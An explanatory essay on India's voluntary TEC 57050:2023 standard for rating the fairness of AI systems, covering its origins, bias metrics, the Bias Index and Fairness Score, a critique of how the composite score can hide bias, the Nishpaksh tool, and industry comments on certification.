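# Avinash Agarwal and India's Telecom Standard for Assessing and Rating the Fairness of AI Systems (TEC 57050:2023)

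## The standard, its author and its three-step assessment

TEC 57050:2023, "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems", is an Indian standard for checking whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others and rating it on a numerical scale. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications, released it on 7 July 2023. The standard is voluntary. An organisation that follows it fills in a questionnaire about the risk of bias, chooses fairness measures and limits that suit the system's purpose, then tests the system against those limits and reports the result.

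According to OpenGov Asia, TEC's job is to write standards for the equipment, networks, systems and services in India's telecom network, which puts lending models and hiring tools well outside its usual work. Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems* gives TEC's first public reasons for taking up AI fairness, which had little to do with telecoms. AI was spreading through healthcare, farming, finance, defence and other fields, and government bodies were already using it to deliver public services, where fairness would become a legal requirement. Start-ups and small firms would also gain credibility if a neutral government agency such as TEC assessed and certified their products. The National Digital Communications Policy of 2018 had called for the adoption of AI, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had published broad ethical principles for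 it. Principles alone do not give developers anything to measure, however, and Agarwal and Nene (2025) point out in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that India had no AI-specific law.

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) make the argument from telecom itself most clearly in a later paper, *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. They look ahead to 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, in which AI is to allocate capacity, predict faults and tailor services to each user. A biased algorithm there could give some areas worse access or route traffic unfairly according to device type. Some of these harms affect places and equipment before they affect people, which broadens the usual idea of a disadvantaged group.

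### Agarwal and the road to July 2023

Avinash Agarwal ran the consultation. BSA's *The Telecom Engineering Centre's Draft Standard on Fairness Assessment and Rating* (2023), comments from a software trade association, opens with his name and post, Deputy Director General for Convergence and Broadcasting at TEC. He had already written a paper on the subject with Harsh Agarwal of Adobe and Nihaarika Agarwal of the Manipal Institute of Technology. *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 19 January 2022) proposed a twelve-point procedure for certifying fairness. It also proposed the Bias Index and the Fairness Score, two composite measures that TEC later put into the standard.

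About five weeks after that paper, on 22 February 2022, TEC sent a letter inviting suggestions on how to assess fairness in different types of AI system. The letter's file number includes the initials of Agarwal's division. The Department of Telecommunications published a notice, *Telecommunication Engineering Centre TEC initiates fairness assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), on 25 February, and Digital Policy Alert gives 8 March as the closing date. According to nasscom (2022), the Indian software industry's association, TEC asked how to classify systems for assessment, which types of bias to consider and which metrics companies already used. TEC released the draft, numbered TEC 57050:2022, on 29 December 2022 (nasscom, 2023). Industry bodies sent comments in the new year, and TEC published the final text in July.

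A week before the draft, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022) described how bias can enter at every stage of a system's life in *A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment*. The official who consulted industry on the standard had also co-invented its scoring method, and he has since co-written several of the technical accounts of it, so those accounts are well informed but not independent.

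### The groups and the numbers

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan. Approval is the favourable outcome, the result an applicant wants. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or caste, by which outcomes should not unfairly differ. The list depends on the use: Agarwal and Agarwal note that gender may belong on it for a recruitment system but not for a model that forecasts breast cancer. For each protected attribute the assessor names a privileged group, the one presumed to be favoured, and an unprivileged group. A fairness metric is a number that compares outcomes or error rates between the two. Three common ones are:

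- **Statistical parity difference**: the rate of favourable outcomes in the unprivileged group minus the rate in the privileged group. Equality gives 0.
- **Disparate impact**: the first of those rates divided by the second. Equality gives 1.
- **Equal opportunity difference**: among people who truly merit the favourable outcome, the share of the privileged group that the model approves minus the share of the unprivileged group. Equality again gives 0.

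In their January 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues computed all three on the German Credit dataset, a public set of records that classes each person as a good or bad credit risk. They took sex as the protected attribute and men as the privileged group. In the training data, the statistical parity difference was −0.0854 and the disparate impact was 0.8816, which implies that about 72 per cent of the men and 64 per cent of the women had a good rating. They then trained a model on these records and ran it on new cases. It correctly rated creditworthy men as good risks more often than creditworthy women, by 6.8 percentage points. It also wrongly rated bad risks as good more often for men than for women, by 13.3 points, a gap about twice as large.

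(Signs need care. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, which describes a software tool for carrying out TEC's procedure, subtract the unprivileged group's rate from the privileged group's when they compute statistical parity, so a positive figure there means what a negative one means above.)

### Where bias gets in

TEC divides bias into the three types that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had earlier distinguished in computer systems in general. Pre-existing bias comes from inequities that the training data reflect. Amazon, for example, trained a recruitment system largely on men's CVs, because most of its technical staff were men, and by 2015 had found that the system's ratings for software jobs favoured male applicants. Technical bias comes from the design of the algorithm or the way developers train it. A developer might compress a loan dataset by keeping only the features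 that predict best overall, and so discard the one that mattered for farmers with seasonal incomes. Emergent bias appears when people use a model in a setting its makers did not build it for. Agarwal and Agarwal give the example of a face recognition model trained on European faces, which is more likely to be unbiased in France than in India.

The type of bias is one of six dimensions in the standard. In their 2025 account, Agarwal and colleagues list the others:

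- the type of data, whether tables, text, images, audio or video (the standard's methods cover tables only);
- the type of model, by how it learns and by how far an assessor can see inside it;
- the component under test, such as the data, the model, the interface or the infrastructure;
- the stage of the lifecycle;
- the level of risk.

If a developer will not share the training data, the certifier cannot check them for statistical parity. Under the January 2022 procedure, the certifier skips that check and states the omission on the certificate.

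Agarwal had worked out the lifecycle dimension most fully. The seven-layer model is patterned on the Open Systems Interconnection model, which divides data communication into seven layers. Each layer has its own checklist because most fairness metrics need a model's predictions, so developers who rely on them discover bias late, when it costs most to fix. The questions quoted below come from the paper's checklists, not from TEC's questionnaire.

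The first layer, requirements and purpose, comes before any work with data, but developers can already misjudge who will use the system and how much bias is tolerable. One check is "How were the tolerance limits for fairness and bias decided?" The second layer is data collection. Groups that had little access to a service in the past leave few records of it, and hired labellers' own perceptions affect the labels. One check here is "How old is the dataset?" The third layer is pre-processing. If a developer deletes every incomplete row as part of a routine clean-up, a community with patchy records may largely disappear from the data.

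The fourth layer is the algorithm, where a developer's personal idea of fairness can shape the code and a poorly chosen technique can fit the privileged group well and the other group badly. The authors recommend simple models over opaque ones because they often perform as well. The fifth is training, where the risk lies in how developers split the data. A skewed training set produces a biased model, while a skewed test set hides a model's bias. The sixth is an audit by people who did not build the system ("Is the auditor independent?"). The seventh is use, where a model that was fair at launch may drift as populations and business goals change ("Have the underlying ground realities changed since deploying the model?").

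The paper then takes the German Credit model through all seven layers, supposing that a lender wants to use it in an Asian country. The model's Fairness Score, on which 1 is ideal, was 0.8963 and rose to 0.9136 after the authors corrected for sex. The January 2022 paper treats scores of 0.9 or more as fair. However, the checklists revealed that the data were old, described people in quite different social and economic conditions, and lacked demographic details that would need protection in the new country. The authors concluded that the metrics gave a "misleading impression" of fairness. This result is hardly surprising, and it comes from a single dataset and an imagined deployment, but it is still a fairly good argument for putting questions before measurements, which is the order TEC adopted.

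### From questionnaire to report

Agarwal's January 2022 procedure began with protected attributes, groups and limits. The standard adds a risk assessment before these. In a hypothetical case that illustrates the whole sequence, a mobile operator uses a model to decide which applicants get a postpaid connection. Postpaid customers pay at the end of the month, so the operator bears the risk of unpaid bills.

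**Bias risk assessment.** The operator fills in a self-assessment questionnaire. According to Agarwal and Nene, it covers risks from the system's components, data types and models, and the answers put the system at high, medium or low risk of bias. BSA quotes phrases from the December 2022 draft that it takes as signs of high risk. They describe a "substantially negative impact on the safety and security of individuals", a significant effect on a person's eligibility for certain benefits, and an aim of materially addressing existing societal biases. The last would make a system built to reduce unfairness high-risk, presumably because its failure would let down the people it was meant to help.

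The Nishpaksh tool shows in more detail what such a questionnaire can contain. Prakash and colleagues group its items into seven domains: data, model, pipeline and infrastructure, interface, deployment, human oversight, and the system as a whole. Users rate each domain on a five-point scale from very low to very high, whereas TEC has three categories. The tool also treats risk differently, giving a low rating to developers who have adopted bias-aware methods and a medium one to those who follow standard methods without thinking about bias. These ratings measure how carefully developers built the system, while the phrases from the draft mostly concern how much harm it could do. An assessor needs to know which is meant, because a carefully built model that decides who receives welfare payments would rate low on the first measure and high on the second.

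The risk category affects the later steps. Agarwal and colleagues explained in 2025 that the level of risk helps determine what test data the assessor needs, how varied the data must be, and which thresholds are acceptable.

In the postpaid case, the answers show that the training records come from existing postpaid customers, most of them men in cities, and that an outside vendor supplied the model without revealing how it works. Both facts raise the risk, but applicants the model rejects can still buy a prepaid connection, which lowers it. If the result is medium, the operator has to assemble a test set with enough women and enough rural applicants, which a random sample of its own customers would not provide.

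**Metrics and thresholds.** The assessor next picks metrics that fit the use and sets a limit for each. The choice of metric depends on whether a difference in outcomes might have a legitimate cause. Statistical parity counts any gap in approval rates, whatever its cause. In their 2022 paper, Agarwal and colleagues call it inappropriate when the groups really differ, as men and women do in rates of breast cancer. Equal opportunity allows for such differences but requires a large body of past cases with known results.

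The same paper recommends setting thresholds as a tolerance band, a range around the ideal value within which a system counts as unbiased. It uses plus or minus 10 per cent and suggests a narrower band where bias is intolerable and a wider one where it matters little. It also cites the four-fifths rule, from 1978 United States guidelines on selecting employees, which finds an adverse impact on a group when its selection rate is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate, and so allows a 20 per cent shortfall, twice the paper's tolerance.

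The mobile operator has a legitimate interest in whether people pay, so equal opportunity is the natural metric. But the operator doesn't know whether the applicants it rejected would have paid. Suppose it takes its test cases from an earlier trial in which it accepted everybody. It adopts both statistical parity and equal opportunity, each with a limit of 0.10 on either side of zero.

Agarwal and Nene say **bias testing** includes process reviews, analysis of the metrics and scenario tests. A process review examines how the team built and checked the system. Scenario tests put the system into conditions that could arise in use and look for gaps that don't show up in the average. Testing should happen both before and after deployment. The 2022 procedure also recommends periodic recertification, because a system that keeps learning from live data can pick up new biases.

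In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from the operator's trial, the model approves 700 of the men and 580 of the women. The statistical parity difference is −0.12, which is outside the limit. Among the people who did pay their bills, the model approves 640 of 800 men (80 per cent) and 532 of 700 women (76 per cent), so the equal opportunity difference is 0.04, which is within the limit. Disparate impact doesn't settle the matter, because a ratio of 0.83 satisfies the four-fifths rule but falls outside a 10 per cent band. Whether the model passes therefore depends on the metric and limit the operator recorded in the previous step, which is a good reason to make the operator choose them before it sees the results.

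A scenario test might then look only at applicants with less than six months of bills in their own name, a group that would include many women whose household connection is in a relative's name. If the model approves 70 per cent of the reliable payers among the men in this group and 50 per cent among the women, the equal opportunity gap is 20 points, even though the model passed comfortably on that measure overall.

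The assessor sets all this out in a fairness evaluation outcome report, for which the standard provides a template. Nishpaksh produces a version in three parts: a summary with the model's details and risk category, a table of scores, and the full questionnaire responses with charts and findings. The tool also gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its metrics, which it calculates by recomputing them on many random resamples of the test data. These intervals would matter for the postpaid model, because its parity gap of 0.12 is close enough to the limit of 0.10 that chance variation in the test sample could determine whether it passes. Bias testing under the standard also produces the composite measures, a Bias Index for each protected attribute and one Fairness Score for the system. Since gender is the model's only protected attribute, the operator would have a single Bias Index, which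 combines the metric the model failed and the one it passed.

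## Whether one score can stand for fairness

The mobile operator's model failed one metric and passed another, and somebody has to decide what the two results mean together. In January 2022, Agarwal and colleagues argued for using a formula to combine such results into one score. Users check AI systems with different metrics, which makes the results hard to compare, and many organisations that buy a system off the shelf have neither the money nor the expertise to test it. A score on a common scale would let buyers compare two products and give an independent auditor something definite to certify. They had in mind website security, where designated agencies already audit sites against an accepted list of common weaknesses.

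Others have since proposed uses for such a score. nasscom suggested that TEC consider a label based on it, so that end users would know more about the systems they use. According to Agarwal and Nene, a study group of the International Telecommunication Union lists both the Bias Index and the Fairness Score in a draft recommendation on testing voice chatbots. If the score will appear on labels and in test reports, how it is calculated matters a good deal.

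### Five metrics and two averages

The 2022 paper uses five metrics. All of them come from three rates, which the assessor measures for the privileged group (p) and for the unprivileged group (u):

- **F** is the share of a group whose label in the training data is favourable.
- **T**, the true positive rate, is the share of people meriting the favourable outcome who get it from the model.
- **E**, the false positive rate, is the share of people not meriting it who get it anyway.

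The table gives the formulas and the values for one model. The authors trained it on the UCI Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 United States census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They treated white people, men and married people as the privileged groups.

| Metric | Formula | Ideal | Race | Gender | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Fᵤ − Fₚ | 0 | −0.1019 | −0.1945 | −0.3831 |
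| Disparate impact | Fᵤ / Fₚ | 1 | 0.5990 | 0.3598 | 0.1429 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Tₚ − Tᵤ | 0 | 0.0052 | 0.1257 | 0.4123 |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | Eₚ − Eᵤ | 0 | 0.0443 | 0.0958 | 0.2509 |
| Average odds difference | [(Tᵤ − Tₚ) + (Eᵤ − Eₚ)] / 2 | 0 | −0.0247 | −0.1108 | −0.3316 |
| **Bias Index** | see below | 0 | 0.1864 | 0.3114 | 0.4948 |

To get the Bias Index for an attribute, the assessor takes each metric's distance d from its ideal value, squares the n distances, averages the squares and takes the root:

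Bias Index = √[(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n]

For race the squares add up to 0.1738. A fifth of that is 0.0348, and its root is 0.1864. The Fairness Score does the same with the Bias Indexes of all m protected attributes and subtracts the result from one:

Fairness Score = 1 − √[(BI₁² + BI₂² + … + BIₘ²) / m]

The squares of the three Bias Indexes average 0.1255, and the square root of that average is 0.3543. Subtracting this from 1 gives the census model a score of 0.6457. Squaring keeps positive and negative gaps from cancelling and gives large gaps extra weight.

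The paper calls a system unbiased on an attribute if the Bias Index is 0.1 or less, and fair overall if the Fairness Score is 0.9 or more. Both thresholds follow from its tolerance band of plus or minus 10 per cent. TEC's standard adopted the two measures, but there is little sign that it adopted the thresholds. In their 2025 account of the standard, Agarwal and colleagues write that the assessor sets thresholds for each use, and that a score near 1 indicates minimal bias. They describe no pass mark for the score and no grades, although the standard's title includes "rating". OpenGov Asia's *India Advancing Responsible AI* (2024) describes the aim as a score for each metric and a combined score, which suggests that the number itself is the rating.

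The operator's postpaid model passes under the 2022 marks, although it failed one of the two tests the operator had set for it. Its parity gap of 0.12 and opportunity gap of 0.04 give a Bias Index of 0.089 and a Fairness Score of 0.911. If the operator had also entered disparate impact, which it would calculate from the same two approval rates as statistical parity, the score would have fallen to 0.877 and the model would have failed. The 2022 paper claims that the Fairness Score can compare systems even where assessors use different metrics. That can't be right if adding a metric that requires no new measurement turns a pass into a fail.

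### The seven cases

Agarwal and colleagues tried the score on seven cases from three public datasets. For each case, they split the records at random, 85 per cent for training and 15 per cent for testing, and trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Four cases use the census data. One uses the original records, and the other three use records resampled by race, gender or marital status to give both groups the same rate of high earners. Two cases use the German Credit data, one with the original records and one with records resampled in the same way by sex. The last case uses an insurer's records of which health insurance customers were also interested in vehicle insurance.

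Balancing the census data for race barely moved the score, from 0.6457 to 0.6508, and made the Bias Index for marital status slightly worse. Balancing for gender raised the score to 0.7025. Balancing for marital status raised it to 0.8909 and also cut the Bias Index for gender from 0.3114 to 0.0687, presumably because far more of the men in the data were married. These results are the best evidence in the paper for the composite measures, because marital status had the largest Bias Index and balancing for it improved the score most.

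The paper says that the seven cases validate the score. This slightly overstates the evidence, because resampling sets statistical parity and disparate impact to their ideal values for the chosen attribute, whatever model the developer then trains. Two of the five inputs were therefore bound to improve.

The German Credit result shows how much this matters. As the previous section reported, the score rose from 0.8963 to 0.9136 after balancing, and this is the only one of the seven cases to reach 0.9. But the model's equal mis-opportunity difference was 0.167, well outside the 10 per cent band and worse than the 0.133 it had before. If one leaves out the two training-data metrics and applies the formula to the three that measure the model's predictions, the score goes from 0.896 to 0.888. The model that earned the pass was, on its own outputs, no fairer than the one that missed it. (It may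 not have been less fair either. The dataset has 1,000 records, so a 15 per cent test set is about 150 people, and chance could easily produce differences of this size.)

### Which numbers drive the score

The formula gives all five metrics equal weight, although disparate impact is a ratio and the other four are differences. When favourable outcomes are rare, a small difference between groups can produce a ratio far from 1. Disparate impact accounts for over 90 per cent of the squared deviation for race in the census case, and for 98 per cent in the insurance case. In the insurance records, about 14 per cent of the men and 10 per cent of the women were interested in the vehicle policy. The difference of 3.4 points is well inside the band, but the ratio is 0.75 and the score is 0.8878. The same difference between groups with rates near 50 per cent would have given a score of about 0.97.

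The paper nevertheless reports no significant gender bias in the insurance data, while it does find gender bias in the original German Credit data, which scored higher. Either the verdicts or the scores are in the wrong order. It isn't obvious which, because a ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths rule, and a person with three-quarters of someone else's chance has a real grievance if the outcome is a job. (It is doubtful that an interest in buying car insurance is a favourable outcome for the customer.) An assessor has to settle that question by considering what the system is used for, but an average of the five metrics ignores the use and is dominated by the largest number.

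A more basic difficulty is that statistical parity and disparate impact, as the 2022 paper computes them, describe the labels in the training data. In the census data, about 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earned more than $50,000, as did 45 per cent of married people and 6 per cent of unmarried people. No model can change these figures, and one that predicted every income correctly would still score only 0.684, despite having no gaps in its error rates. The random forest scored 0.646, so most of its shortfall reflects American incomes in 1994 rather than the model. Some of the income gaps surely reflect discrimination, and a developer who trains on such data ought to know about them. Others probably don't, because the unmarried group includes everyone who has never married, many of them young.

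This also gives vendors a reason to keep their training data private, since the certifier then skips both metrics. The insurance model's score would rise from 0.888, a fail, to 0.991, which is nearly perfect. The authors suggest that the law could require some developers to share their data. Without such a law, a buyer comparing two scores may well miss the certificate's note about the skipped metrics.

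Assessors can avoid the problem by measuring parity on the model's decisions, as the mobile operator did, but then the metrics conflict. If T and E are the same for two groups, the gap in their approval rates is (T − E) multiplied by the gap between their shares of deserving applicants. In the postpaid trial, 80 per cent of the men and 70 per cent of the women paid their bills. With a T of 0.8 and an E of 0.3 for both groups, the model would approve 70 per cent of the men and 65 per cent of the women. Closing that gap would create one in the error rates. The 2022 paper acknowledges that combining metrics may involve an inherent trade-off of this kind, but the formula cannot record which side of it the assessor chose.

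### Dilution

Averaging over attributes can hide a serious bias. A system with nine protected attributes might have a Bias Index of 0.3 on one and zero on the other eight. The mean of the squares is 0.09 / 9 = 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the Fairness Score is 0.9. The system therefore counts as fair by the 2022 mark, even though its bias against, say, one caste is three times the tolerable level. In general, when only one of m attributes is biased, it lowers the score by its Bias Index divided by the square root of m, so an assessor can raise the score by adding attributes on which nobody expected any bias.

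Dilution also happens inside the Bias Index. If a lender approves men who are bad risks 20 percentage points more often than women who are bad risks, and the groups are equal in every other respect, the average odds difference is −0.1 and the Bias Index is exactly 0.1, which passes.

The score also misses bias against combinations of groups. In a population with equal numbers of urban men, urban women, rural men and rural women, all equally deserving, a model might approve 80 per cent of the urban men and rural women but 40 per cent of the urban women and rural men. Men, women, urban people and rural people would each have an approval rate of 60 per cent, so statistical parity would be perfect on both attributes. Agarwal and colleagues say that testing all attributes together is difficult while testing them one at a time is practical. They are right, but testing attributes one at a time doesn't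 measure "overall fairness".

### What the authors can reply

Nobody has to read the Fairness Score alone. Under the 2022 procedure, the certifier checks every metric against the tolerance band, plots them all on a graph and calculates a Bias Index for each attribute before deciding. Someone who did this would notice the 0.167 in the German Credit model, and a Bias Index of 0.3 whatever the other eight were. I think this answers most of the examples above, if the certifier is careful.

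It does less for the buyer, for whom the single score was intended and who will see only that number on the label. The procedure also has no rule for a system that passes on the score but fails on a metric. The paper treated the bias in the balanced German Credit data as dealt with.

They can also say that the marks were never meant to be rigid. The paper warns that inflexible thresholds are impractical and lets the band vary with the use. But its procedure also recommends keeping the band fixed, ideally, "for proper benchmarking". This conflicts with the advice on flexibility, and the case for a common scale depends on a fixed band. By December 2022 Agarwal and Agarwal had moved towards flexibility, writing that tolerance for bias varies by case and by region and that a single end-to-end process for assessing fairness "may not be feasible". BSA (2023) complained that TEC's draft accepted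 this point about metrics but still prescribed the scoring.

The 2022 paper raises the question of who should decide which attributes to protect, and admits that an assessor could manipulate the choice of privileged and unprivileged groups to get a favourable result. The formula makes this easier than necessary. Swapping the two groups only changes the sign of the difference metrics, but it replaces disparate impact with its reciprocal. For race in the census data, the swap would raise disparate impact from 0.599 to 1.669 and the Bias Index from 0.186 to 0.304.

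### Nishpaksh and the COMPAS test

Nishpaksh, the open-source tool that Prakash and colleagues presented in January 2026, also calculates the composite scores. After the risk survey, the user picks metrics and thresholds in a web dashboard, looks for features that may stand in for a protected attribute, and runs the model. According to its project page at IIIT-Delhi, a technology institute, the tool handles supervised models on tabular data, which is also the standard's scope.

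The authors tested it on COMPAS, a dataset of American defendants often used to study bias in predictions of reoffending. They trained three logistic regression models, which turn a weighted sum of a person's characteristics into a probability. The "fair" baseline had constraints meant to equalise favourable outcomes between groups. The other two models had no such constraints. One used features related to race, and the other used features related to gender.

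The Nishpaksh paper redefines the Bias Index. The 2022 formula measures each metric's distance from its ideal value, while the paper's version measures it from the baseline model's value. A developer might find that useful for seeing whether a new version of a model has drifted from an old one, but it can't support a certificate, because the baseline gets a perfect index by definition, however biased it is.

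The COMPAS results show the danger:

| Metric | "Fair" baseline | Race-bias model | Gender-bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Disparate impact minus 1 | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalised odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

In Prakash and colleagues' table, the baseline is further from parity than the race-bias model on all five metrics, although they write that it is the closest of the three models to parity. They print no Bias Index or Fairness Score for the models, but both can be calculated from these rows. The baseline's Bias Index is 0.378 and the race-bias model's is 0.182 when measured from the ideal values, but the order reverses when they are measured from the baseline, at 0 and 0.196.

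There may be an innocent explanation. The table doesn't show which attribute each column measures, and if the baseline's figures are for sex and the race-bias model's are for race, the columns aren't comparable. The paper also codes reoffending as 1, although its formulas treat 1 as the favourable outcome, and it doesn't say whether the authors reversed the labels. The equalised odds figures are more clearly wrong. They should be double those printed, because the paper defines that metric as the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates.

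Nishpaksh also calculates disparate impact by dividing the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, while the 2022 paper does the reverse. Nishpaksh's ratio has no upper limit. Using it, the original census case, measured from the ideal values, would score about −0.64 instead of 0.65. *A Blended Likelihood Approach for Achieving Fairness Using Naive Bayes* (2026) repeats the marks of 0.1 and 0.9 but gives a Fairness Score formula that averages only over metrics, with no step for combining several attributes. A buyer who sees a Fairness Score of 0.9 would therefore need to know which paper's formula, which metrics and which groups were used.

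## Who should assess, and what India has done with the standard

A buyer would also want to know who calculated the score, because a developer that assesses its own product chooses the groups, the metrics and the test data. In January 2022, Agarwal and colleagues asked whether users could trust a developer's own claim to fairness, and proposed a certificate from a neutral body instead. They compared this with website security audits, which use the OWASP Top 10 as the accepted list of weaknesses.

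The analogy is a good argument for independence, but it makes fairness auditing look easier than it is. A security auditor starts with the list, whereas a fairness auditor must first decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to tolerate, and two honest auditors could decide differently. The paper also leaves open who would appoint and pay the auditors.

### How certification would work

The 2022 procedure has twelve steps. The first ten lead to the certificate:

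1. List the protected attributes.
2. Name the privileged and unprivileged group for each.
3. Set the tolerance band.
4. Compute statistical parity difference and disparate impact on the training data, and check them against the band.
5. Train the system on those data.
6. Run it on test data.
7. Compute the three metrics that compare error rates between groups, and check them against the band.
8. Plot all the metrics on one graph.
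9. Calculate the Bias Indexes and the Fairness Score.
10. Decide whether to issue the certificate.

The paper leaves any repairs to the developer, which at least keeps auditors from certifying their own advice.

Step 5 places training after the data check, so the certifier knows that the model came from the data it examined. Under step 11, the certifier loses this assurance when developers withhold their training data. It skips steps 4 and 5 and tests the finished model on a dataset that is close to balanced on every protected attribute, so that any gap in the results points to the model.

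The paper doesn't specify where the balanced test data should come from. Often only the company using the model, or a similar company, has records of which customers paid their loans or phone contracts. If the developer withholds the training data and also supplies the test data, the certifier can check very little independently.

Step 12 is periodic recertification, for which the authors set no interval. The interval could matter a good deal if, for example, the mobile operator retrains its postpaid model every month on the customers it has accepted. The model would then learn nothing about the people it turned away, and a small bias against rural women could grow without any change to the code.

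### From law to certificate

In September 2025, Agarwal and Nene placed certification in a scheme of five layers, each narrower than the one above it. Under this scheme, governments pass laws that require AI to be fair. Standards bodies define what fairness requires, then write procedures for testing it. Universities and companies supply the tools and metrics, and developers and auditors certify that a system has passed.

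The paper then applies the layers to India. The TEC standard occupies the second and third, and Nishpaksh and the two composite measures make up the fourth. The top layer contains a national strategy but no AI law. The paper's table describes certification only as "evolving". The gaps in law and certification are probably connected, because a vendor has little reason to pay for a certificate that no law or regulator requires.

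Agarwal and Nene insist that self-certification is not enough without outside oversight. They note that companies test their own systems but generally don't issue certificates based on the results. They favor universities as auditors, considering them less likely than firms to have corporate conflicts of interest. They report proposals for leading institutions to set up fairness laboratories that would assess systems voluntarily. Universities would be more independent of vendors, but they may be less independent of the state. IIIT-Delhi researchers developed Nishpaksh with government money and a government co-author, so the institute would be an awkward choice to audit a ministry's own system.

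In a February 2022 statement carried by Business Standard, TEC first suggested itself as the "neutral government agency" that would certify products. According to BSA, TEC expected in its December 2022 draft that regulators in some sectors might require certificates from third-party auditors. Agarwal and Nene write that the final standard includes certification processes and a report template, "potentially facilitating fairness certifications". Prakash and colleagues designed Nishpaksh's reports to match TEC's certification template and intend them for both self-assessment and independent audit. TEC is not the certifier in any of these accounts, so it seems to have moved from offering to certify products to writing a procedure that companies can use to assess themselves or auditors can use to assess them.

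The standard is voluntary, though some summaries online call it mandatory. TEC described its project as "Voluntary Fairness Assessment" from the start, in a statement reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ Machine Learning Systems*. The confusion may arise because TEC also predicted in that statement that there would be legal requirements for AI in government and the courts. A regulator could still make the standard compulsory for the companies it supervises, but the obligation would come from the regulator's rule.

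### What industry asked for

BSA, whose members include IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, wrote to Agarwal on 27 January 2023. It welcomed a voluntary standard but objected to most measures that might be used to enforce one. It argued that the standard would no longer be voluntary or flexible if regulators could demand third-party certificates. It also argued that any assessment a company had to pass before selling a system could become an unjustified barrier to market entry.

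BSA wanted the standard to cover only high-risk uses. It argued that speech-to-text tools should not have to meet the same standards as AI for procedures in operating theatres. For high-risk systems, it preferred self-assessment to audits. It said that experts had not agreed on criteria for auditing AI bias, and quoted a Stanford professor's judgement that the audit ecosystem was "immature, at best". Auditors in other fields have professional bodies that set baseline criteria and ethical rules, and colleges that train them, but AI auditors had neither. BSA therefore expected the quality of audits to vary widely and to depend on their price. It also objected that companies would have to give sensitive personal data to firms that might misuse it.

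Some of these reasons count equally against self-assessment. A company that assesses itself has no agreed criteria either, and it has an interest in the result. The lack of criteria is also a fairly good reason to write a standard. BSA also complained of a shortage of bias detection tools, but IBM and Microsoft publish free ones. Prakash and colleagues count more than seventy bias metrics in IBM's. BSA's points about training and privacy are harder to answer. An audit for caste bias needs records that show people's caste, and a company may never have put that information in one file. Step 11 of the 2022 procedure lets a developer keep its training data private, but the certifier still needs test cases that include the protected attributes.

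BSA's submission is strongest on the division of duties between developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it. A developer can describe the training data but usually can't see what happens after a sale, while a deployer sees the outputs and hears the complaints. BSA found that TEC's draft didn't clearly divide duties between the two. The postpaid model shows why a clear division is needed. Two of the five metrics in the 2022 formula require training data, which the vendor holds. The other three should be measured on people like the operator's applicants, and the operator has those records. Neither company could produce a meaningful Fairness Score without the other's help, and each can blame the other if the standard doesn't say who must provide what.

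nasscom took a middle position. In its comments of 10 February 2023, it called TEC's approach a good one and agreed that industry needed uniform metrics. It doubted, however, that one standard would fit every sector, because what counts as bias depends on the use. It proposed that TEC try the draft out with the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) in telecoms, and work with the securities regulator and the central bank on sandboxes, supervised trials in which companies test products before launch. It also suggested testing the draft on the government's own AI tools. Its examples were Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers pass through airports by face recognition, and Faceless Assessment, under which tax officials examine returns without meeting the taxpayer.

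This was a sensible way to test the draft, and starting with government systems would have spared private firms embarrassment from the first assessments. The standard's methods are for tabular data, so they would have suited the example with tax records, but they can't examine how well a system matches faces, as the other example would have required.

nasscom's smaller requests are practical. It wanted a glossary, worked examples by sector, and a step that masks personal information before testing. It also asked TEC to remove the notes beside the risk checklist in case they prejudiced the auditor. nasscom evidently expected someone other than the developer to fill in the checklist, or at least to review it.

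The table sets some of these requests beside the final standard, as Agarwal and Nene and Agarwal and colleagues described it in 2025.

| Request | From | Final standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only high-risk uses | BSA | Grades systems as high, medium or low risk and adjusts the testing |
| Identify the stages of the lifecycle | BSA | Names stages from data collection to deployment |
| Don't prescribe how to score bias | BSA | Keeps both composite measures; thresholds depend on the use |
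| Replace audits with self-assessment | BSA | Starts with a self-assessment questionnaire but includes certification |
| Separate developers' and deployers' duties | BSA | Neither account describes a division |
| Consider a label based on the score | nasscom | Neither account describes a label |

Only the request about the lifecycle looks like a clear success. BSA had complained that the draft used the term repeatedly without explaining it. The omission is odd because Agarwal had published a paper on the subject a week before the draft came out. Nasscom's comments show that the draft already had a checklist for classifying risk, so the risk grades were not a concession. TEC mostly kept Agarwal's original design for scoring and certification.

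### What has followed since 2023

Most activity around the standard has been research. In November 2023, TEC signed an agreement with IIIT-Delhi to develop tools for assessing the risk of bias and a framework for certifying AI systems. The institute's Centre for Artificial Intelligence was to lead the work, according to India Education Diary's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre and Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology Forge MoU*. OpenGov Asia reported a similar agreement with Amrita University.

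IndiaAI, an initiative of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, paid for Nishpaksh, the tool that came out of the work at IIIT-Delhi. Agarwal and Nene explain that the state had to pay because no existing fairness toolkit calculates the Bias Index or the Fairness Score, and a company would struggle to sell a new toolkit when others are free. Public money may be needed again if universities are to run assessment laboratories for a voluntary standard.

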